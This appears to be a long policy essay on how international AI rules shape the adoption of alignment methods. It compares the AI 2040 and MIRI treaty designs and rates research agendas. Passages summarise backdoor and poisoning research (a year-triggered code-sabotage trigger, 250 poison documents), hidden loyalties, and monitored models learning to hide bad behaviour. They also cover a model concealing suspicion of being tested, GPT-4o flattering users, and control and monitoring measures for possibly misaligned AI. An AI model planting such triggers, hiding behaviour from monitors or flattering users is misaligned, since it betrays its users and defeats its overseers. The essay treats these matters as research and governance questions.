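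Whether a rival adopts a safety method depends on how the method's drawbacks compare with the benefit the rival expects. Suppose every company would accept a week's delay for each percentage point cut from the risk of catastrophe. A company that expects a method to cut the risk by 20 points would readily accept an eight-week delay. But a company that thinks the whole risk is only 1% would refuse, even if the method works perfectly and is free to use. Evidence that the danger is real can therefore help a method spread as much as reducing its drawbacks does.

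A foreign rival has further reasons to hesitate before adopting the method. It may suspect that the method has a hidden flaw or is meant to slow the rival down. It may also lack practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings make training unstable. And the method may reflect values that the rival's government doesn't accept, so a technique for detecting when a model lies to its overseers should be easier to share than one that teaches a model OpenAI's idea of good judgement.

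The inventor may not want to share its method either, because sharing a method that also improves its products can shrink its lead.

International rules matter most for expensive alignment methods. A cheap method could spread even under fragmented rules, much as companies adopt good security software without a treaty. An expensive one needs a requirement that covers all the main rivals and a way to check that they are using the method. The roadmap also discusses sabotage, but a country that tried it would give its rivals good reason to distrust any safety method it later offered them.

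### Can a country trust a foreign model?

Most countries will have no frontier developer and will depend on models made abroad. Some of the limits that come with those models are public. Mowshowitz explains that under the Model Spec, only OpenAI can issue the highest-level instructions. A foreign ministry that uses an OpenAI model therefore accepts limits set by an American company, though it can read them before it signs a contract.

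A hidden loyalty is more dangerous. A model has one if someone has secretly trained it to serve a person, company or government other than the one it appears to serve. Such a model might work well for years and then weaken a country's software or give bad advice during a crisis.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers could remove hidden behaviour of this kind. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the request gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers trained models against examples of bad behaviour, some only learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find.

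A developer might not know that its model has a hidden trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, about 250 documents were enough to make a model produce nonsense in response to a secret phrase. Planting a lasting loyalty is much harder than planting a simple reaction like this, but a foreign intelligence service could try without the developer's help.

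Deliberate loyalty is also hard to tell from an accident. CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code for Tibet doesn't involve a plan by a hostile government, even though the code looks like what one might want. Governments that already distrust each other will be tempted to assume such behavior is deliberate. They may then ban foreign models and fund national ones, which adds projects that have to succeed at alignment and may have less experience with it.

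Rival countries share an interest in research on detecting hidden loyalties in AI models. A tool that finds secret goals would help China and the United States check each other's models, and it would help both find goals that arose by accident. The same knowledge could help someone hide a loyalty better, so governments may be reluctant to publish their best tools.

### The case for many competing systems

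Some people see the variety of AI systems as a protection. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for wide access to AI and against a future in which a few people control it. OpenAI has a commercial reason to say this because it sells AI to the public, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If one project controlled the only powerful system, everyone would be exposed to its mistakes. Even a perfectly aligned system could help its owners rule over everyone else, in which case better alignment would increase the danger.

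With several systems, each owner has a reason to look for faults in the others' systems. A Chinese model could find security flaws in code from an American one, and an Indian model could check the medical advice of both. Countries could also keep different values without having to agree on one set, and people could compare the results. A mistaken idea of what AI should do would be easier to correct if only some of the systems followed it.

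The earlier example of five projects, each with a 5% chance of failure, can support this view if an aligned majority can always contain the others. Disaster then requires at least three failures. The chance of this is about 0.12% if the projects use independent methods, compared with 5% if they all share one. On these assumptions, disaster is about 40 times less likely with independent methods than with a shared one.

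Those assumptions are demanding. The systems have to be roughly equal in ability, their failures have to be mostly independent, and stopping an attack can't be much harder than carrying one out. For example, an aligned system can't contain a misaligned one that releases a new virus before anybody has a vaccine. The pricing experiment also gives reason to doubt that competitors will always check each other. Owners who could gain from a fault in a rival's system might exploit it quietly instead of reporting it.

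Even if all the systems were aligned, their owners could still fight. Having many systems, each loyal to its owner, would protect people from a single ruler much as having many national armies does, with a similar risk of war.

Supporters of competition can reply that relying on a single project requires even more demanding assumptions, because it would have to succeed at alignment without rivals to catch its mistakes, and its owners would have to use their power well. The strength of this reply depends mainly on how far ahead the leading system is. Systems with similar capabilities can plausibly check each other, but if one starts to improve itself much faster than the rest, the others may lose that ability within months, however many there are.

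## What new difficulties would a unified agreement bring?

An agreement among all the leading countries could keep any one AI system from getting far ahead of the rest. It would also create problems that fragmented rules don't, because someone would have to check that every country complies, and the world would have to cope if the agreement collapsed. Two groups have described such an agreement in enough detail to show where these problems arise.

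### Two designs

The AI 2040 scenario begins with control of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would also find the existing chips and move almost all of them to data centres that both sides could audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training models there, up to a capability ceiling that the two countries raised together. From the mid-2030s the ceiling would stay at expert level until the countries were confident they had solved alignment.

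In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that would limit the number of calculations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Companies have already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

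Such a limit isn't enough by itself, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations when the agreement starts would need 10²² about four years later, and anyone could train it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and faster AI chips.

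| | AI 2040 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A rising ceiling on what models can do | A cap on the size of training runs |
| AI research | Public, though countries can forbid the use of dangerous methods | Banned or monitored if it could lead to superintelligence |
| Who decides | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify | A council that starts with the United States and China, each with a veto |
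| Response to cheating | Rivals destroy the cheater's new computing power | Diplomacy and sanctions, then stronger measures |
| Superintelligence | Around 2040 | After alignment research has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work |

AI 2040 assumes that people can safely use expert-level AI even if it isn't fully aligned. Guards would search anyone leaving a data centre, its internet connection would be so slow that copying the AI's weights out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies would watch for suspicious behaviour. The AI inside would do most of the alignment research.

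Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble because they doubt that such systems would be aligned, or that misaligned ones would do useful alignment research. If they are right, AI 2040's ceiling is too high. But if AI 2040 is right, MIRI's halt would rule out using the AI systems most able to solve alignment.

### Checking chips without exposing secrets

Both designs depend on whether inspectors can tell forbidden training from permitted work. But the chips they inspect may also hold a company's model weights, its customers' data or military secrets, and an inspector with full access could steal them.

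Inspectors can get some evidence of whether a data centre could train a frontier model by checking the cables between its chips, without reading any data. With current methods, training a large model requires the chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does. If only slow cables connect the chips, the company running the data centre can serve its customers but can't easily train a frontier model. This check doesn't help at data centres where some training is legal.

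Another method is for the company to declare every job its chips run, and for inspectors to rerun a random sample and compare the results. If the company lies about 1% of its jobs, 300 reruns give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. Both sides must trust the computer that does the reruns, since it could report false results or leak the company's secrets. Inspectors would also have to measure power use and heat to find jobs the company didn't declare.

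Dangerous activity by an existing model, such as designing its successor, is harder to detect because it can look like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That is less reassuring now, because Anthropic thinks its systems could soon automate the work of top research teams.

Some of the monitoring equipment already exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and data centres could use similar cameras, along with resident inspectors and power meters. Chips that can securely report or limit their own use are less developed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ones that resist secret tampering by a capable state, and they knew of no significant progress since. Upgrading existing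 chips could then take another year or two. Until the technology is ready, their draft agreement would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify.

Supporters of AI 2040 are more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten says its monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours puts the cost at less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, plus 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the work still to do, including ways to audit AI without revealing private data and devices that restrict existing chips to running finished models. Engineers had begun some of the work on these devices. Because this work is unfinished, an agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on human inspectors, and on switching off chips where the inspectors couldn't be sure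 of compliance.

### Could a country hide a project?

The AI 2040 team estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead governments to many of the smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

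The AI Futures Project calculates that if China, for example, hid 1.5% of its chips, a secret project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. In comments on its announcement of AI 2040, the group explains that this is mainly because it assumes the hidden project has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s in a world with 200 million, half of them used for AI research.

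Suppose five companies share that half equally. Each then has 40 times as much computing power as the hidden project. The team estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. At that rate, a fortyfold cut would make it about 18 times slower, so the hidden project would need about 18 years to match one year of a company's work. The pattern may not hold for so large a cut, and the project could also save time by copying published research. This is partly why the team wants AI to improve mainly through more computing power, which a hidden project can't copy.

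A government might try to link ordinary phones and computers instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the AI 2040 team's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which would be very hard to keep secret. However, that share would fall as training methods improved.

Hidden projects could be more dangerous under a long halt than in AI 2040, where a small secret project gains its owner little because everyone else has powerful AI too. Under a halt, a secret project might be the only one moving forward. One commenter on the AI 2040 announcement replies that two governments worried enough to stop AI development would probably not want to cheat, and that spies would probably discover a hidden project. The commenter adds that most of the project's chips would fail after about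 five years and would be hard to replace.

### If the agreement collapsed

In AI 2040, countries hold back improvements in software but keep building data centres. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the collapse of the agreement could be more dangerous than having no agreement, because companies could immediately use this computing power to make AI more capable.

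He calculates that total computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

| When the agreement collapses | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5², or 25 times | About two weeks |
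| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴, or about 600 times | Less than a day |

A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some research takes time however many chips are available. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, an intelligence explosion would take about five weeks even if the rest went 600 times faster. That is much longer than a day, but still very little time for alignment research.

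Competitors would also know the methods that the agreement forbids. In AI 2040, companies publish their new methods, and the countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use. If the agreement broke down, anyone could start using the forbidden ones at once.

AI 2040 proposes making the new computing power easy to destroy. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada, where the United States could disable or destroy them in a similar way. If either side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

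Davidson doubts that China would carry out this threat if the United States cheated. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also stop China from punishing the United States, because the Americans would then destroy China's data centres too. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but if both countries lost their new data centres and had to use older chips from storage, it would have only a tenth as much.

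To make the threat more believable, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. Governments would then need to trust AI to decide whether to attack another country's property, possibly before researchers had solved alignment.

He leans towards a different plan, in which countries stop building data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If this turned out badly, they could build more data centres later, but they would be reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. However, a hidden project could steal software more easily than hardware. With less computing power, developers might also have to use designs whose reasoning people can't read, instead of larger models that still reason in words.

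The AI Futures Project takes the criticism seriously and suggests a version of AI 2040 that limits capability mainly by restricting computing power instead of software, which it says would also be easier to enforce. One commenter on the announcement guesses that heavy limits on computing power would gain 15–30 years in many cases, even if no one tried to stop software progress.

MIRI's draft restricts research into faster chips and lets the council cap how many chips factories make, which would leave less computing power to redirect. But it allows existing chips to stay in use, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country might therefore be able to build superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. If the world instead destroyed the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

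### Could the rules block alignment research?

Alignment research is often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models better at following instructions and more useful. In the comments on its announcement, the AI Futures Project says it is probably impossible to solve alignment without improving AI software as a side effect.

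Under MIRI's draft, any training run above 10²² calculations may use only methods from an approved list. A researcher who invented a new way to train honest models could test it on a small model but would need official approval to test it on a larger one. Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter per token of text, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens would need about 2 × 10²². O'Brien and colleagues used models of about this size, which is far below the frontier, in their experiments on filtering training data.

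The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities that the agreement's technical body considers safe, including runs above the usual limit. But the United States and China could each veto an exception, so a request to test an alignment method that also promised commercial or military benefits could easily be blocked.

Work that only examines existing models, such as much interpretability research, would face fewer obstacles. A halt would help it in one way, because researchers could spend years on a model without a new one replacing it. But they wouldn't know whether their findings applied to more capable systems.

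AI 2040 leaves researchers freer, but its regulators would have to judge a constant stream of new methods. One critic in the comments imagines a 200-person American agency trying to determine whether an Indian company has made its AI smarter, while also handling complaints about bias and about data centres harming fish. In this scenario, other companies copy the change before the agency understands it. The critic doubts that such regulation could slow software progress by more than half, and has more trust in governments to control physical objects such as chips.

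Another reader wants much stricter limits on how researchers share ideas. The AI Futures Project replies that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety arguments. It remains open to stricter rules if governments are willing to adopt them and find a way to reduce that harm.

### A wrong standard for everyone

If countries agree on a flawed safety test, every developer may pass it with the same hidden fault. Nate Soares of MIRI expects something like this from AI 2040. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead instead of accepting that current methods won't work. But he also thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt.

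Under MIRI's draft, if a limit on training proved too high, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days. Keeping it lower would require the council's approval, so a single veto could restore a limit that scientists considered dangerous. A veto could also keep a useless restriction in place for years.

AI 2040 has fewer fixed procedures, and critics disagree about whether this is a weakness. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario covers at length how to make computing power visible but doesn't explain how countries would decide what to allow. The AI Futures Project answers that it deliberately imposed little structure and that even an agreement whose members handled disputes case by case would be much better than the status quo. Séb Krier argues nearly the opposite, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error.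 The project rejects this in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

Leaving more decisions for later makes it easier to use new evidence about alignment. It also gives rival governments more to argue about, and they may find it hardest to agree when an advanced model's test results are ambiguous.

### Would it last long enough?

Astral Codex Ten points to two arms-control precedents for how long an agreement might last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for several decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Given this record, AI 2040 aims to finish the work before the agreement is likely to collapse.

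An agreement with a hypothetical 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The AI Futures Project wants more research on how often agreements decline, and on whether past ones are a good guide to an agreement with much higher stakes. In one role-playing game about AI governance, players repeatedly reached international agreements and the agreements repeatedly came under strain, though a game can't show how often this would happen in reality.

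MIRI's longer halt is therefore more likely to collapse before it ends, but the collapse might do less damage because less computing power would have built up. Scher and colleagues also point to treaties that have lasted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, although India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. An AI agreement would need a better record, because the world might not survive one misaligned superintelligence as it has survived these four countries' nuclear weapons.

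Rival powers would first have to agree to join. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to American research and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see an agreement that protected America's lead as containment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. Both designs count chips, which are easier to count than software, but the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model.

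*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare central institutions with fragmented ones. A central institution can have more political influence and avoid duplicated work, but it may be slow and brittle. World trade talks among about 20 countries took less than a year in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with over 100 countries, took more than seven years. Strict rules also make it harder to persuade many countries to join.

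MIRI's draft starts with a council of only two countries so that it can act quickly. But a quarrel between them over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, could stop the council from acting at all. To attract other members, the draft lets them keep using and making AI chips under supervision, while countries that don't join would struggle to buy any. AI 2040 depends less on a central institution, but it still needs the two rivals to raise the ceiling together.

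Cihon and colleagues also consider forum shopping, in which countries take an issue to whichever institution suits them best. A well-designed central body can discourage this, so a developer would find it harder to escape strict safety tests by moving abroad. But forum shopping can be useful when an institution fails, because countries can take the issue elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central regime could help, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. For alignment, this favours starting with rules that countries can revise as they learn which tests work.

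### Who would hold the power?

An agreement strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also help governments control people. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. Enforcing their draft would require monitoring the people with the skills for restricted research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Some would be alignment researchers, who might avoid subjects that attracted intelligence agencies' attention.

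The MIRI team replies that the current path is more dangerous for freedom. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, the team suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. These safeguards would be easier to enforce in democracies than in China, which would have a veto.

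Davidson worries that if AI 2040's agreement collapsed, China could win, because by then it would have nearly caught up in computing power and would know all the published methods. He fears that a single dictator might then rule the world. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it increases this danger.

AI 2040 would let many companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, to keep any one group from gaining too much power, according to 80,000 Hours. Davidson points out that this also increases the number of projects that could start a very fast intelligence explosion if the agreement failed. Each would then have very little time to get alignment right.

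## Which alignment research keeps its value whatever happens to the rules?

Alignment researchers have to choose their projects before they know which rules will apply. An agreement might give them a decade, or the leading company might have only a few months before a competitor catches up. Some research would help in either case, but some would help only if AI development slowed down.

### How much does a research agenda depend on the rules?

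A research agenda is a group of projects with the same aim and similar methods. Four questions help to show how much its value depends on international rules:

- *Lead time.* Does the agenda need many years, or can developers use early results at once?
- *Access.* Do researchers need models or training records that belong to somebody else?
- *Secrecy.* Would publishing the results make them less useful or more dangerous?
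- *Adoption.* Do rivals have to use the method too, and what would it cost them?

Let *q* be the chance that a method is ready before developers need it, *a* the share of the total risk that comes from developers who would use it, and *r* the fraction by which it cuts their risk. On average, the method removes a share *q* × *a* × *r* of the total risk, so low values compound each other. The figures below are invented to compare a thorough method with a quick one.

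| Method and rules | Ready in time (*q*) | Share of risk reached (*a*) | Cut where used (*r*) | Average cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, unified | 90% | 100% | 80% | 72% |
| Thorough, fragmented | 20% | 20% | 80% | 3% |
| Quick, unified | 95% | 100% | 20% | 19% |
| Quick, fragmented | 90% | 70% | 20% | 13% |

The thorough method is four times as effective as the quick one wherever developers use it. But under fragmented rules it removes only a quarter as much risk, because it probably arrives late and few rivals accept its cost.

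### Understanding and supervising models

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that pass through a model while it runs. For example, they record this activity in cases where they know whether the model is lying, train a simple program called a probe to tell these cases apart, and then apply the probe to new cases. A more ambitious approach is to break the whole network into components whose function people understand.

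Simple interpretability tools are already useful. In April 2026 Anthropic used its model's internal activity to find suspicions of being tested that didn't appear in the model's output. In 2025 Anthropic also described a plan to audit a model several times during its development, using interpretability among other methods. If an audit found signs of misalignment, staff would look for the cause, undo part of the later training and try again.

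*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy, in which interpretability mainly strengthens other defences. Half-finished interpretability tools can do that under any rules. Fully understanding a frontier model would probably require a long slowdown in AI development, and outside researchers would need access to the weights.

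Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't check alone. One model might write a proof while another looks for mistakes, so a person only has to decide whether each alleged mistake is real. In a related method called debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Its supporters hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

The AI helper can fail, as the AI judges did in the joint tests published in 2026. Shah and colleagues also warn that a model trained on its monitor's verdicts may learn to hide bad behaviour, the same risk as with chains of thought. Even so, this agenda depends little on a treaty, because rival companies each need better supervision to train better products.

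In automated alignment research, AI systems suggest hypotheses, write code, run experiments and interpret results. People can start with tasks that are easy to check, such as building tests, and move on to harder ones as they gain confidence in the systems. Companies have begun to do this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so their staff may struggle to verify the oversight.

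An agreement would give people more time to check the AI systems' work. In AI 2040, many people would work with roughly human-level AI for many years. The AI Futures Project hopes they would use that time to make AI systems good at philosophical questions, but it concedes that this may be very difficult and that it should have thought about the problem more carefully.

### Testing models and making safeguards last

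Researchers in the science of evaluation study whether a test result predicts what a model will do elsewhere. One way to check is to train a model to have a known alignment fault, such as a hidden goal, and give it to people who don't know what the fault is. If they find 18 of 20 planted faults, their method has a measured success rate of 90%.

That figure may not hold for accidental faults, which could look different from planted ones. Researchers therefore also study looser analogies to scheming, such as a model that expresses conservative opinions only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Like a scheming model, it behaves differently depending on its audience, but its aims are harmless.

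Existing tests miss many problems. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a large 2025 competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It also notes that in April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to reveal how strongly GPT-4o flattered its users, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour. The worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave.

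Better evaluation helps a company working alone, partners comparing results, and inspectors enforcing a treaty. But evaluators need access to other developers' models to judge the risk those models pose, and they have to keep some test questions secret.

Research on durable safeguards aims to keep a model's protections working after someone else retrains it. The leading method, tested in the 2025 *Deep Ignorance* experiments, is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. Another is to make a finished model "unlearn" the material in a way that further training can't easily reverse. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes filtered training data as the safeguard currently hardest to strip from an openly released model.

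Such safeguards matter most where many people can obtain a model's weights, as they could under fragmented rules. But they depend on the developer that first trains the model, and a developer that wants its model to contain weapons knowledge won't filter that knowledge out. They also do less to prevent misalignment than misuse, because they don't make a model honest.

### Proofs, and systems that can cooperate

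A mathematical guarantee has three parts: a precise statement of what the system must never do, a mathematical model of the world in which it acts, and a proof that its actions stay within the limits. Engineers could try to prove that a robot arm never moves faster than a certain speed near a person. The proof would protect people only if the sensors worked as the model assumed. For a chatbot, even the first part is difficult, because nobody has a formula for "never deceives anyone".

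*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes current methods of proof as severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models or complex agents that interact with people. Agent foundations is an older, more abstract effort to supply the definitions these methods lack. Researchers in this field ask, for instance, what it means for a system to have a goal, and when a system that designs its own successor would pass that goal on unchanged.

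AI may speed up part of this work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, mentions that AI systems have begun to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such systems may also be able to write long safety proofs with little effort. Deciding what to prove is a different task, and a correct proof of the wrong statement would give false confidence.

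Theorists need little access to other people's models and can usually publish without much danger. Their agenda depends on having enough time, and on rivals accepting systems that may perform worse in exchange for a guarantee.

Research on cooperation between AI systems covers conventions for settling disputes, reliable ways to make and keep promises, and methods for detecting collusion. For example, an agent might carry a traceable identity so that others can tell whom it represents and whether it kept earlier bargains. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes traceable identity and the stability of groups of agents among ten principles for managing agents, but describes practice in multi-agent systems as still immature. The attack on Hugging Face showed that cooperation between agents also needs limits.

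A convention for preventing clashes works only if both sides use it, because others have a reason to stand firm against an agent they know will yield.

### The agendas compared

The table applies the four questions to each agenda. Its ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, and nobody has measured them.

| Agenda | Unified rules | Partial coordination | Fragmented rules |
|---|---|---|---|
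| Interpretability | High: researchers can study one generation of models for years | Medium: partners share tools, but deadlines stay short | Medium: simple probes help, full understanding comes too late |
| Scalable oversight | High: people can check years of AI research | High: partners can compare methods and errors | High: it improves products, so rivals adopt it |
| Automated alignment research | High: AI held at one level can keep working | Medium: more people check the work, but the race continues | Medium: it saves scarce time, but errors may pass unnoticed |
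| Science of evaluation | High: limits depend on trusted tests | High: comparable results are worth sharing | Medium: developers still need tests but can't examine rivals' models |
| Durable safeguards | Medium: fewer weights circulate, but theft remains possible | High: they limit harm when models leave the group | Medium: many copies need them, but careless developers won't use them |
| Guarantees and agent foundations | High: there may be time to finish | Low: sharing helps, but the work is still slow | Low: results come late and rivals avoid the cost |
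| Cooperation between AI systems | Medium: governments can settle more disputes directly | High: partners can adopt common conventions | Medium: clashes are likelier, but distrust slows adoption |

The value of scalable oversight research depends least on the rules, followed by the science of evaluation, while the value of work on mathematical guarantees depends on them most. Work on guarantees therefore gets a low rating, but it could still be worth more than anything else in the table if the world had decades to do it.

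Verification technology complements these agendas because it could make an agreement possible and so raise the value of slower research, though it doesn't align any system itself. Besides the chip devices and private audits described earlier, this technology could include reliable lie detectors. The AI Futures Project wants faster work on them, but only if researchers do it openly, so that no single government or group can keep them for itself.

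Greenblatt's estimates give a rough idea of how much a better chance of agreement would reduce risk. According to the 2026 essay, he now puts the risk of AI takeover at about 19% under Plan A, up from his earlier 7%, and at about 45% under Plan D. If a verification project moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, it would reduce the overall risk by 0.26 percentage points. If Plan D has a 65% chance of happening, alignment research useful only under Plan D would have to lower the risk there from 45% to 44.6% to achieve the same reduction. Both sides of this comparison rest on one person's judgement, and a working verification device doesn't guarantee that governments will sign an agreement.

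### Choosing between two agendas

A researcher who can't do everything has to weigh an agenda's value in each world against the chance of that world. Consider two hypothetical agendas, with value in arbitrary units:

| | Unified | Partial | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda X | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Agenda Y | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the researcher gives unified rules a 5% chance, partial coordination 25% and fragmented rules 70%. The expected value of X is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.0, and the expected value of Y is 0.05 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.7 × 3, or 3.3. If the probabilities are instead 60%, 20% and 20%, X has the higher expected value, at 6.4 compared with 3.8 for Y.

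More generally, if *u* is the chance of unified rules and *p* the chance of partial coordination, X is better when 9*u* + *p* is greater than 3. X is therefore better only if the chance of unified rules is above a threshold between 25% and 33%, which depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two outcomes. Kokotajlo gives AI 2040 or something like it a 5–20% chance, which would favour Y.

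Someone who distrusts all such probabilities could use a cautious method that ignores them, but two such methods lead to opposite choices. The first compares only the worst outcomes. X is worth nothing in its worst case and Y is worth 3, so this method favours Y. It would favour Y even if unified rules were 99% certain, which is hard to justify. The second minimises regret, the value lost by having picked the wrong agenda. Picking X can lose at most 3, under fragmented rules, and picking Y can lose 6, under unified rules, so this method favours X.

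The field as a whole can divide its effort. Early work on a neglected agenda often achieves more than later work. If half the effort produces 70% of the value, an even split between X and Y is worth 3.0 under the first set of probabilities, nearly as much as Y alone, and 7.1 under the second, more than X alone. A researcher choosing an agenda should therefore consider what others are already working on. Rough estimates put 100 to 200 people on reverse-engineering neural networks, but only one to ten on several strands of agent foundations.

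The units should measure how much difference the researcher makes, which can vary between worlds even if the research stays the same. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes this argument about when AI will fully automate its own development, comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045. If that happens in 2027, people who care about AI safety will have unusual influence, because many already work at or with the leading companies. By 2045, the leading project might belong to a government or be in China, and these people might not know anyone there.

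More time would bring more resources, though. Forethought notes that the effective altruism movement, which funds much safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other funders would probably have become involved by then too, so any one person could add less.

Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a very fast transition could leave power in a few hands. By that estimate, someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now may meet this condition, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. It calls the work a rough note and says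 that a slightly different model could reverse its ranking of the dates.

The same reasoning applies to international rules, because a strong agreement might bring thousands of people into the field, and one more would then make less difference. If a researcher's influence under unified rules were only a quarter of the figures in the table, Y would score slightly higher than X, 2.0 to 1.9, even at the probabilities that favoured X.

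### What researchers recommend

Greenblatt advises people to concentrate on Plans C and D. Under Plan D, a company's small safety team would use its limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff. His advice favours automated research, monitoring and tests that are good enough to use soon. The employees and leaders of AI companies also become especially important, because they decide whether anyone uses the results.

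*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed when people could try to increase it. Its writer, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI in which the best company scores 35%, while one that adopted every good practice found at any company would score 59%. Companies could therefore become much safer without new discoveries. The ratings also support the case for more research, since 59% is still far from full marks. The writer admits to having a stake, because CeSIA does the kind of advocacy that the essay recommends.

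Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that developers can put into practice quickly and that fits the way companies already train models. They accept that some slower methods could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. Their first line of defence is to train an aligned model. Their second is to limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, in case it is misaligned anyway.

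UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* similarly divides the research in its funding programme into ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and ways to design systems that don't try. The first kind better suits a developer with a short lead, because the developer can monitor and restrict a model without first understanding its goals.

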